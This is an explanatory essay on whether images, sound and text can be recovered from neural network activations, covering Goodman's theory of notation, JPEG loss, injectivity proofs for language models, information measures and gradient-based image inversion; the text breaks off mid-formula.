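# Recovering Images, Sound and Other Non-Discrete Content from Neural Network Activations

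## What it means to recover an image from activations

A neural network that works with images takes in a grid of numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue at each pixel and turns them step by step into other numbers. The numbers it computes along the way for a given input are its activations. A network for sound does much the same with a recording, which it receives as a long row of air pressure measurements. People can't make sense of activations by reading them, but researchers have learned to work backwards from them, sometimes to a picture or sound close to the original.

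How closely a reconstruction can match the original image matters in practice. If a company deletes its users' photographs but keeps the activations, the photographs may still be recoverable. If a model misses a hairline fracture in an X-ray, a reconstruction may help show whether the fracture was lost in the early layers or remained in the activations.

A network might permanently discard some of a picture's detail, as the JPEG format does to make photograph files smaller. Or it might only scramble the picture, so that someone with the right method could unscramble it. To tell which, you first need to define what counts as getting a picture back, which is less obvious than it is for a tune.

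### Scores, performances and pictures

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard account of the difference in *Languages of Art* (1968). When two pianists play the same piece on different pianos, the sounds differ in many small ways, but a listener with a good ear could write down the notes from either performance and end up with the same score. Goodman made this a requirement: "Given the notational system and a performance of a score, the score is recoverable." In *Preserving the autographic/allographic distinction*, the philosophers Magnus and D'Cruz (2015) quote that line and disagree with it, for reasons involving pixels.

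The feat is possible because of the kind of symbols a score uses. Goodman calls them characters, and a character includes all the marks that count as the same symbol. Every printed or handwritten "a", for example, belongs to one character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives his two conditions. The characters must be disjoint, so that no mark belongs to more than one of them, and finitely differentiated, so that it is always possible in principle to tell which character a mark belongs to.

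A scheme can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Goodman imagines a scheme of straight lines in which every difference in length, however small, makes a different character. The characters are disjoint because no line has two lengths. But every ruler has some error, and the line could have any of infinitely many lengths within that error, so nobody could ever establish which character they were looking at.

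Goodman sets corresponding conditions on what the characters stand for, and adds that no character may be ambiguous. English meets the conditions on marks but not those on meanings, because "cape" can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and "man" and "doctor" both apply to some people. Musical scores in standard Western notation meet both sets of conditions, with some exceptions.

A picture has no list of characters, so it fails from the start. Any change in colour, shape or size, however slight, may make it a different picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Digital Art* illustrates the contrast with a toy bank and a mercury thermometer. The bank holds up to 50 dimes and shows the count as a numeral, so it has 51 possible readings and anyone can tell which one is showing. On the thermometer, any difference in the height of the column counts as a different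 temperature, so a reader can always ask for another decimal place. Pictures are like the thermometer because for any two pictures, however similar, there is a third that is more like each of them than they are like each other.

Goodman calls such schemes "dense", but density alone does not make symbols hard to tell apart. Between any two fractions there is another fraction, yet nobody confuses the written numeral 1/2 with 2/3. With pictures, the in-between cases are also harder to tell from their neighbours than the neighbours are from each other, so a reader cannot always tell which one they are looking at.

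Content is non-notational if arbitrarily small differences in it can matter and no finite alphabet can spell it out. Photographs and tones of voice both have such content. A transcript of a quarrel can seem mild because it leaves out the tone of voice.

Someone reconstructing a musical score can stop once every note is right, because the result is then the score itself. There is no such point when reconstructing a picture, so the person doing it has to decide how close is close enough for a given purpose.

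### But an image file is just whole numbers

One obvious objection is that the images that go into neural networks are digital, and a digital image seems to be a good notation. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, consider a grid of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue, which gives more than 16 million colours. The number of possible images on that grid has nearly 14 million digits, but it is finite. Anyone can copy such an image exactly, number by number, as a student can copy out a poem word by word. D'Cruz and Magnus conclude that digital images belong with poems and not with paintings.

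Goodman considered a similar case, a scheme of black and white grid patterns that all happen to be pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on digital art, his answer was that the scheme is digital as long as we treat its members as patterns, where only certain differences count. Once we treat them as pictures, they belong to a larger scheme that includes all other pictures, and that scheme is dense because any difference may count.

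Philosophers still argue about whether this is right. John Zeimbekis holds that people can replicate digital pictures but that the pictures are not notational. As Magnus and D'Cruz restate his argument, no two monitors are quite alike, so the "same" pixel has a slightly different size and colour on each, and no sharp line separates a slightly odd version of one colour from a version of the next. Pixel A can therefore match B, and B can match C, without A matching C, which rules out clearly separated characters.

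Magnus and D'Cruz reply that the same argument would imply that music has no notation. Pitch is also continuous, hardly any performed middle C has exactly the official frequency, and some pitches between C and C sharp are ambiguous. Since music does have a notation, they would rather give up Goodman's requirement that a score be recoverable from any performance. In their view, the table of colour values is the score and the lit screen is the performance. A green dot might come from a monochrome monitor with its one kind of pixel switched on, or from a colour monitor showing one particular green out of millions, and nobody can tell which from the dot alone.

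An image file is a table of whole numbers, distinct from both the picture it shows and the scene it records. Someone can recover the table exactly and check this by comparing the two tables. Recovering the picture has no such definite end point. A camera or scanner makes the table by averaging the light from the scene over each small cell of a grid and rounding the result to a whole number. This removes many fine differences in the scene before a neural network receives the image, so "the original" can only mean the table for the network.

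An example from Greenberg (2022), *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, gives another reason not to treat pixel values as letters. A dial with five settings shows how much water a tank holds, from 0 to 4 gallons. In one version, each further 45 degrees means one more gallon. In the other, someone matched settings to amounts by rolling a die. Both versions are discrete and use the same five settings and the same five amounts. Greenberg argues that the rule linking signs to content makes the first version picture-like.

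If you misread the dial by one setting, you are off by one gallon on the orderly version. On Greenberg's scrambled version, 90 degrees means an empty tank while its neighbours mean 2 and 3 gallons, so a small slip can cause a large error. Pixel values work like the orderly dial. Changing a blue value from 128 to 127 barely alters the picture, whereas changing one letter in "cat" can produce "bat", a word with an unrelated meaning. A near miss is therefore useful for an image in a way that it often isn't for text, even though a computer stores both as whole numbers.

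The border between discrete and non-discrete content is not sharp. Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, notes that C and C sharp are separate notes on a piano but have a continuum of pitches between them on a violin, and that a patch of colour can also be described in RGB values. Kozak doubts that the distinction can explain how perceiving differs from thinking, but here it only has to explain why "the same picture", unlike "the same score", needs a stated tolerance.

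### What a network does with the pixels

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights, which are multipliers set during training. It then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes on the output. The encoder is the network, or part of a network, that maps an input to activations.

Many current image encoders are vision transformers. A common size, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The grid of tokens persists from layer to layer, but the tokens exchange information at every layer, so the token for a patch of sky soon also reflects the roof below it. Near the end, many models reduce the grid to one pooled vector that summarises the image, either by averaging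 the patch tokens or by using an extra token that gathers information from all of them.

The image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The patch tokens of one layer contain just as many (196 × 768 = 150,528), but the pooled vector has only 768, or one for every 196 numbers in the image. So it makes little sense to ask what "the activations" keep without saying which ones.

A single number in a layer's activations does not usually correspond to a property a person could name. Suppose a picture has only a brightness of 5 and a contrast of 3, and a network stores their sum, 8, and their difference, 2. Neither stored number is the brightness, and the 8 alone could also come from a picture with brightness 6 and contrast 2. But the two stored numbers together determine both properties, since half of 8 + 2 is the brightness and half of 8 - 2 is the contrast. In a real layer, each property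 is spread over many of the layer's hundreds of numbers, and each number contributes to many properties. Researchers call such a representation distributed. Failing to find a "hue number" in a layer is therefore no evidence that the layer has lost the hue.

### What it looks like when detail really is gone

JPEG is a good reference case because we can see where it loses information. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from completely flat to finely chequered. The weights are called coefficients. This step is reversible apart from small rounding errors.

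The rounding that comes next is irreversible. Suppose one coefficient is 37 and the step size for its pattern is 10. The encoder divides 37 by 10, gets 3.7, rounds it to 4 and stores the 4. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies 4 by 10 and uses 40 as the coefficient. Every value from 35 up to but not including 45 is stored as 4, so the 4 doesn't determine the original value. Typical settings use larger steps for finer patterns, where people are less likely to notice the damage.

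This is lossy coding, a form of compression that deliberately maps many inputs to one code, so nobody can restore the exact original from the code alone.

It is still possible to guess slightly better than 40, because small coefficients are more common than large ones in photographs, so the true value is more often in the lower half of the range. Always guessing 39, for example, might do slightly better on average. This improvement comes from background knowledge about photographs in general, called a prior, and not from this particular photograph. The prior hardly matters for one coefficient, but it matters a great deal for a decoder, which is a model trained to turn activations back into an image or a sound. A decoder trained on millions of faces can use its prior to fill in a very convincing face.

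The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, separates the two sources of detail. If Y comes from X, and Z comes from Y alone, then Z holds at most as much information about X as Y does. In symbols, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here X could be the pixels, Y the pooled vector and Z the decoder's picture. The decoder cannot recover detail that the pooling step removed, though it can generate something in its place. If two portraits differ only in their eyelashes and produce the same pooled vector, then any eyelashes in the reconstruction come from the prior.

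The inequality holds for a decoder that sees only the activations. If the decoder also gets a caption or a thumbnail, some of the recovered detail may have come from there. The inequality also limits only the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. Turning the 8 and 2 of the toy example back into 5 and 3 adds no information, but it helps anyone who wants the brightness. Similarly, a late layer can make it much easier to tell that a picture contains a dog than it was from the pixels, even though the pixels held all the evidence.

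### Why an attempt might fail

Suppose someone tries to read a car's number plate from a network's activations and gets nonsense. The cause might be a collision, where two different inputs, such as photographs with different plates, produce exactly the same activations. No reader, meaning any method of getting content out of activations, can then tell the two inputs apart. JPEG creates collisions by design, as when it stores all values in the range from 35 to 45 as the same number.

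Some images must collide, meaning they produce the same pooled vector, because there are far more possible images than possible vectors. The vector's 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each, while the image's 150,528 values take up about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each. But nearly all of those possible images are coloured static, so this count doesn't show whether any two real photographs collide. Mathematicians call a map with no collisions injective, and there are theorems about when a network is injective, but they typically assume numbers of unlimited precision.

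Recovery can also fail at the precision limit, where the two plates produce different activations but the difference is smaller than the rounding or noise in the system. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so activations of 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1. The stored values look just like a collision, but the remedy is different. Running the same network with finer arithmetic may make the two plates distinguishable again. That would not help with a true collision, which would require using an earlier layer or a different network.

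Alternatively, the activations may encode the plate clearly, but the method failed to extract it. This is reader failure, and a better reader fixes it. The decoder may have had too little training, or it may have read the pooled vector when the plate was encoded in the patch tokens.

The three can look identical from the outside because the attempted recovery produces nonsense in each case. If a reader gets plates right in new photographs far more often than it would by guessing, then the information was in the activations, but we can conclude very little if it gets them wrong. To show convincingly that a network has destroyed a detail, we need two inputs that differ in that detail but produce the same activations. Failing to recover the detail, even repeatedly, is not enough.

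### Degrees of success

Success needs as much sorting as failure. Imagine that the input was a photograph of a till receipt with a total of 14.30. There are at least four things a researcher might mean by having recovered it:

1. The exact input: every pixel value is right.
2. The input within a stated tolerance: say, no pixel is off by more than 3 levels out of 255.
3. A single property: the total was 14.30, whatever the rest looked like.
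4. A merely plausible image: a crisp, realistic receipt, with a total of 41.80.

Recovering the exact input achieves all the other kinds of recovery, but those others have no clear order among themselves. A method might recover the receipt's total correctly without producing an image. A plausible receipt with the wrong total may well look better to a casual viewer than a blurry one that is faithful on average.

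Researchers mostly report image quality with a few standard scores:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) puts the average squared pixel error, MSE, on a logarithmic scale, 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) decibels for 8-bit images; higher is closer.
- SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images; 1 means identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart two images are in the activations of a separate trained network, usually weighted to agree with human judgements; lower is closer.
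- Reconstruction FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall activation statistics of a set of originals with those of their reconstructions, using a standard image classifier; lower is better.

PSNR is the closest of these to a stated tolerance, but it averages error over the whole image, so it can hide serious local errors. If every pixel of the receipt is off by 8 levels, the PSNR is about 30 decibels and most people would see a slightly wrong shade. The PSNR is also about 30 decibels if one pixel in a thousand is off by the full 255 levels and the rest are perfect. If those bad pixels spell out the total, the reconstruction loses the most important information on the receipt. SSIM and LPIPS are more sensitive to structure, but they also reduce a whole image to one number. Reconstruction FID compares a set of reconstructions with a set of originals rather than each reconstruction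 with its own original, so its value can be good even if every total is wrong.

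## When an encoding can be undone in principle

To prove that a network has destroyed a detail, someone has to produce a collision, which is a pair of inputs that differ in that detail but give the same activations. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that collisions almost never exist in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. The theorem is about text, and parts of it do not hold for pictures.

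A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state alone. A collision here means two different prompts that produce exactly the same last-token state.

Several steps inside a transformer are many-to-one, but such a step causes a collision only if two prompts reach it with vectors that it merges. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers before rescaling them, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into the same vector.

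### Why language models almost never have collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts, s and s′, and look for the weights that would make them collide. Write θ for all the weights together and r(s; θ) for the last state that prompt s produces. The squared distance between the two last states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide exactly where h is zero.

The operations in these models are real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near every point the function equals a power series. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. So either h is zero for all weights, or the weights where it is zero form a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area, and the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in it is zero.

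A network with a single weight w is a small example of this. It multiplies its input by w and then applies GELU, a smooth function common in transformers, which multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The inputs 1 and 2 give the same output only when w = 0 or w ≈ −0.51. A w picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value.

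It remains to rule out that h is zero for all weights, and one choice of weights that makes it nonzero is enough. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can choose weights that reduce the last state to the last token's vector plus a vector for its position, so the two states differ. If the prompts end in the same token but differ earlier, one can set the model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, so that the last position copies from a position where they differ.

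This covers one pair of prompts. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs, and a union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Von Strauss (2025) stresses in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the argument depends on this finiteness.

Random starting weights therefore avoid every collision, and they continue to do so after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map can collapse a region of possible weights to zero volume only at exceptional points that themselves have measure zero, so training can't collapse the distribution of possible weights onto the collision set.

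There are exceptions, but someone has to build them deliberately. For example, if an engineer gives two tokens exactly the same starting vector, any two prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use will produce the same activations.

### Reading prompts back from real models

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. To see whether this matters in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted anything closer than 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per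 model.

Some different prompts must still produce the same last state once its numbers are rounded. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits, and a prompt of 4,000 tokens can carry almost 68,000. The last state has 4,096 numbers, which hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. There are therefore more prompts of that length than possible rounded states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so a test on ordinary text has essentially no chance of finding two that share a state.

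If no two prompts share a state, the prompt should be recoverable from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which relies on the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. To find the first token, SIPIT tries candidates from the vocabulary, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose state matches the observed first state. It then fixes that token and repeats the search for each later position.

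This makes the search short. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, although there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. On 100 such prompts, ten of them made up of random tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. Trying them in random order also worked, but took more than an hour.

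SIPIT needs the state at every position because it checks each token against the state at that token's position. With only the last state, it can't check a guess at the first token without also guessing all the others. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* leaves an efficient method for that case to future work. A follow-up, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), describes SIPIT as reconstructing the prompt from the last state, which is more than the original paper claims.

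Recovering a text from only the final state of its last token may be very hard. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several transformers and trained a second network to regenerate 512 tokens of text from that state. The second network got 5.01% of the tokens right when the frozen model had been trained to predict the next token, 4.67% when the frozen model was untrained, and 33.5% when it was an autoencoder, which is trained to regenerate its own input.

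This is consistent with the theorem, because the last states in Badger's experiment may all differ from one another without being a usable record of the text. The autoencoder result shows that the second network can extract text from a single vector when the vector holds it in a convenient form, though a stronger network might extract more text from the ordinary models too.

Badger distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". In the strict sense, every possible output comes from exactly one input. In a weaker sense, no two inputs in some finite dataset share an output, and he expects almost any model to pass that test. In a practical sense, someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100, a processor for AI data centres. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information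 is missing". That follows for exact states if "invertible" has the second meaning. For rounded states, it also depends on how far apart the states are.

### Continuous inputs do not fit into fewer dimensions

Brightness and air pressure vary continuously, so an image or a sound clip can be treated as n real numbers, each of which can take any value in some range. If a network maps these numbers continuously to fewer than n activations, some different inputs must produce the same activations, whatever the network's weights.

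The simplest case is a continuous map from a flat disc to a single number. Around any circle inside the disc, the number either stays constant or goes from its lowest value to its highest along one side and back along the other, taking every value in between at least once on each side. Either way, two different points on the circle give the same number.

For higher dimensions, the argument uses a 1912 theorem by Brouwer. If a continuous map from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has no collisions, then its output contains a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. If a network turned n pixel values into m activations, with m smaller than n, and had no collisions, then appending n − m zeros to each activation vector would give a map into n-dimensional space that also had no collisions. But the last n − m entries would always be zero, so the output could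 not contain such a ball, which contradicts the theorem.

An encoder that maps images with 150,528 continuous pixel values to a pooled vector of 768 numbers therefore cannot be injective. At any image where the encoder is differentiable, a small pixel change in any of at least 150,528 − 768 = 149,760 independent directions leaves the pooled vector unchanged to first order.

Continuity is essential here. Without it, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, note that one-to-one maps from many dimensions to one exist but don't keep nearby inputs close together. Ordinary network layers are continuous, so they can't encode inputs this way.

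The argument also doesn't apply to the patch tokens, because a layer of ViT-B/16 has exactly as many patch-token values as the image has pixel values. The network's first step multiplies the 768 pixel values of each patch by a 768 × 768 matrix. A random square matrix has an inverse with probability one, so anyone with the matrix can solve for the pixels. The later layers are harder to analyse, but their dimensions don't force them to lose information.

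The dimension argument also requires that the pixels be free to vary independently. Geiger and Kubin consider a system that adds two numbers, X₁ + X₂. If the two vary independently, the sum loses one of the two dimensions. If X₂ always equals −0.01·X₁³, each value of the sum leaves at most three candidates for X₁. Photographs are probably somewhere in between, because neighbouring pixels are closely related but sensor noise slightly disturbs each one independently. The dimension argument implies that a pooled vector loses some information, but this could be only the noise or part of a face as well.

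### Whole-number pixels

Image files contain whole numbers, so there are only finitely many possible images of a given size (256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). The language-model proof also required the number of possible inputs to be finite.

Much of the proof seems to carry over to vision transformers, which Nikolaou and colleagues list as an open problem, but this is an inference, not a published theorem. A vision transformer with GELU is real-analytic in its weights, like a language model. For any two different images, it should be possible to choose weights that give different vectors to a patch where the images differ and then pass that difference on to the pooled vector. If so, a vision transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic would almost surely have no collisions among 8-bit images, even in its pooled vector. This is compatible with the dimension argument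 because images with whole-number pixel values are isolated points, and the unavoidable collisions can all involve images with fractional pixel values.

Extending the existing proof to trained image encoders would take more work, because it covers gradient descent on the loss that language models use, and image encoders often use other losses. Someone would have to check that gradient descent on those losses also cannot collapse the distribution of weights onto a set of zero volume.

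Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't satisfy the assumptions. If the one-weight network from before used ReLU instead of GELU, the inputs 1 and 2 would both give 0 for every negative w, so they would collide for half of all possible weights. A wide layer makes it less likely that two images lose every difference, but the guarantee no longer follows from smoothness. Von Strauss treats ReLU networks as slightly outside the formal scope of the theory. Clipping weights or gradients during training and updating weights in low precision are also outside it.

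*QuoVLA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem for language models to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It argues that such a model gives different inputs different internal representations. The argument assumes a finite set of inputs, a finite vocabulary of visual tokens, and a conversion that never turns two different pictures into the same tokens. The paper does not prove this last assumption, although the conversion is where a picture's fine detail is most at risk.

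### Counting the bits

Exact arithmetic gives each activation infinitely many digits. With a fixed number of digits it becomes possible to count, and the count for ViT-B/16 looks like this:

| What is stored | Numbers | Bits per number | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 8 | 1,204,224 |
| Patch tokens of one layer, 14 × 14 × 768 | 150,528 | 16 | 2,408,448 |
| Pooled vector | 768 | 16 | 12,288 |

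Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck* that a layer of d numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kd) possible states. So even if every image has a different exact pooled vector, an average of at least 2¹¹⁹¹⁹³⁶ images share each rounded vector.

The number of usable vectors may be even smaller if the system that receives them cannot distinguish vectors that are very close together. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) considers a transformer with precision ε, which cannot distinguish inputs closer than ε. If its prompt has m vectors of d numbers each, and a radius r limits their size, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs. With r = 10, ε = 0.01 and a single pooled vector of 768 numbers as the whole prompt, the limit is 2,001⁷⁶⁸ vectors, or about 2⁸⁴²².

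That is still an enormous number. Giving a unique label to each of a quadrillion photographs, surely more than people have ever taken, requires only 50 bits, which would fit in four of the pooled vector's 768 numbers. So although the pooled vector cannot distinguish all possible images, it could in principle distinguish all real photographs.

However, a pooled vector can be unique to one photograph without describing it. Someone who has the photographs on file could use the vector to find the right one, but someone who has only the vector could recover the picture only if the vector described it. Similarly, you can use a library's shelf mark and catalogue to find a book, but you can't work out the text from the shelf mark.

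The patch tokens, by contrast, have room for twice as many bits as the image file contains, so counting bits can't show that they lose information. They may still lose some, because a network could use the room to store the same few facts about the image many times.

### Different, but by how much?

Suppose every 8-bit image has a different exact pooled vector, and all the vectors' entries lie between −10 and 10. The 768 entries must then encode 1,204,224 bits, an average of 1,568 bits each. Dividing the range of each entry into 2¹⁵⁶⁸ − 1 equal steps cuts the space of vectors into fewer cells than there are images, so at least two images share a cell. Their vectors differ by no more than 20/(2¹⁵⁶⁸ − 1) in any entry. That is less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, far below the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format, which is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The encoder would be injective, but nobody could ever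 use its output to tell those two images apart.

What matters in practice is whether the inversion is stable. One standard way to express this is a pair of bounds that hold for all inputs x and y:

c‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖

A map f is called bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that c‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖ for all images x and y. The upper bound means that a change to the image changes the activations by at most C times as much. The lower bound is the important one for recovery, because it means that an error in the activations grows by a factor of at most 1/c when the image is recovered.

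Injectivity alone gives no such number. *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025), a paper about a widely used vision transformer, states in an appendix that a continuous map with no collisions on a compact set (for pixel values, a closed and bounded one) has a continuous inverse. Small enough errors in the activations therefore lead to small errors in the image, but "small enough" could mean one part in a thousand or one part in 10⁴⁷⁰.

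The map f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.001·x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, never sends two different inputs to the same output. Multiplying the second output by 1,000 undoes it. If both outputs are rounded to two decimal places, x₁ can still be recovered to within 0.005, but x₂ is lost completely because the second output is never more than 0.001 and always rounds to zero.

For language models, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT tolerates errors in each hidden state as long as they are smaller than half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens. Von Strauss measured two related quantities in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. One is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a sample. The other is an estimate of the constant c, where the distance between prompts is the number of tokens in which they differ.

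Von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, which changes the network while leaving its activations finely graded. The estimates of c also shrank as prompts got longer. The raw margins grew with depth, as in Llama-3.1-8B, but von Strauss attributes this to the vectors getting longer. The margins were roughly the same at every layer once he corrected for length.

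Images probably have much smaller margins than text. Two different prompts differ by at least one token, but two different images may differ by only one level of blue in a single pixel, and training usually encourages an image encoder to ignore such small differences. Some networks avoid this problem because their architecture guarantees an exact inverse, but most image encoders do not have one.

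### Why mutual information does not settle it

Mutual information is useless for measuring how much of an image is left in the activations of an ordinary network, because such networks are deterministic and the same image always gives the same activations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains why. Let X be the input, T the activations of some layer, and I(X; T) their mutual information. If X is continuous and the network uses an activation function such as tanh, I(X; T) is infinite at every layer for almost all weights. If X is one of n equally likely inputs, almost all weights give each input its own activations, so I(X; T) is log n at every layer, before and after training.

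An encoding can lose part of its input even when the mutual information between the input and the output is infinite. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and take the map that keeps X₁ and drops X₂. The output contains every binary digit of X₁, and each digit gives one bit of information about the pair, so the mutual information is infinite. But the output contains no information about X₂, which can only be guessed.

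Geiger and Kubin propose another measure for such cases, the relative information loss. They round the input to k binary digits, calculate the fraction of its information that is still unknown given the output, and take the limit as k grows. Dropping X₂ gives a relative loss of one half. In general, keeping M of N continuous coordinates gives a loss of (N − M)/N.

This is more informative, but it gives every digit the same weight, so it doesn't measure what a person would miss. *Relative Information Loss in the PCA* (2012) illustrates this with an 8-bit number, where losing the first bit and losing the last bit both count as a loss of one eighth. In a pixel, an error in the first bit changes the brightness by 128 levels, while an error in the last bit changes it by one. Rounding a continuous brightness to any finite number of digits counts as a loss of 100%, because infinitely many digits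 are missing. If X₂ is nearly a copy of X₁, as neighbouring pixels often are, dropping X₂ still counts as a loss of one half, although you could guess it very well from X₁.

Some systems have both infinite mutual information and infinite loss. Geiger and Kubin's example is the centre clipper, which engineers use to suppress echoes. It passes louder samples unchanged but sets every quiet sample to zero, so the original values of the quiet samples cannot be recovered.

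Researchers argued for years about mutual information in neural networks before this was clear. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small tanh network on 4,096 inputs of 12 bits each and reported that the mutual information between the input and each layer first rose, then fell for most of training. They interpreted the fall as the network discarding irrelevant detail, and suggested that this was why deep learning generalises so well. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU and saw no such fall.

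Goldfeld and Polyanskiy argue that the true mutual information between input and activations in the tanh network was 12 bits throughout training, for almost all weights. The curves moved because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each activation into one of 30 bins and treated activations in the same bins as identical. They were therefore measuring clustering. As training went on, inputs with the same label produced activations that were closer together, so more of them fell into the same bins. This clustering makes the inputs harder to tell apart when there is noise, but each input still had its own distinct activations.

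Lorenzen and colleagues built the rounding into the network by training it with activations that could take only a limited set of values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The mutual information fell during training in the output layer, and in tanh networks it also fell in the last hidden layer. In ReLU networks it did not fall in any hidden layer. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision. These results are for particular datasets, so they concern the second of Badger's three senses. Wide layers can easily give each of a few thousand inputs its own code.

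Adding noise also makes mutual information meaningful, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe for networks with a little random noise in every neuron. For example, the inputs to the earlier map, which multiplies x₂ by 0.001, could each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each output. The standard formula for such a channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power), then gives about 6.6 bits for x₁ and 0.007 bits for x₂. Without the noise, both values would be infinite.

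### What resizing removes first

The discussion so far has started from the 224 by 224 table that the encoder receives. Most photographs are much larger, so software shrinks them first, and that step is irreversible for almost any network that follows.

For a photograph of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, each pixel of the small version stands for about 38 pixels of the original. Simple resizing methods average them. Two neighbouring pixels with values 100 and 110 average to 105, and so do 90 and 120. Black and white stripes one pixel wide can turn into the same flat grey as a blank wall. Number plate letters 12 pixels tall shrink to about two pixels, which is too small to form most letters.

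The photograph has 5,760,000 values and the small version has 150,528. If the pixels were continuous and free to vary, the relative information loss would be 97.4% by Geiger and Kubin's formula. The loss of visible content is usually far smaller because neighbouring pixels are so alike, but fine print and distant faces are often lost.

Geiger and Kubin also prove that when one system feeds another, their absolute losses add up. An encoder with no collisions adds nothing to the loss from resizing, but its activations alone still allow recovery of at most the 224 by 224 table. Any extra sharpness in a reconstruction comes from a prior. A researcher who wants to measure only what the network lost therefore has to compare the reconstruction with the resized photograph, because a comparison with the original also includes the loss from resizing.

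## Searching for an image that matches the activations

SIPIT recovers a prompt by trying tokens until one produces the right hidden state. The same search is infeasible for images, because a single patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 256⁷⁶⁸ possible values. But pixels, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, so you can start from an unrelated image, measure how far its activations are from the target, and adjust all the pixels at once to bring them closer.

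### How the search works

Suppose someone has a photograph's activations at one layer and a working copy of the network, but not the photograph. The search goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on this image and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Calculate the mismatch, usually the sum of the squared differences between these activations and the photograph's.
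4. Use backpropagation, the calculation that normally shows how to adjust a network's weights, to find how a small change in each pixel would change the mismatch.
5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leave the weights alone, and return to step 2.

R. J. Williams proposed inverting networks by backpropagation in 1986. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to the much larger image networks of their day and added a preference for natural-looking images. They search for the image x that minimises

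‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

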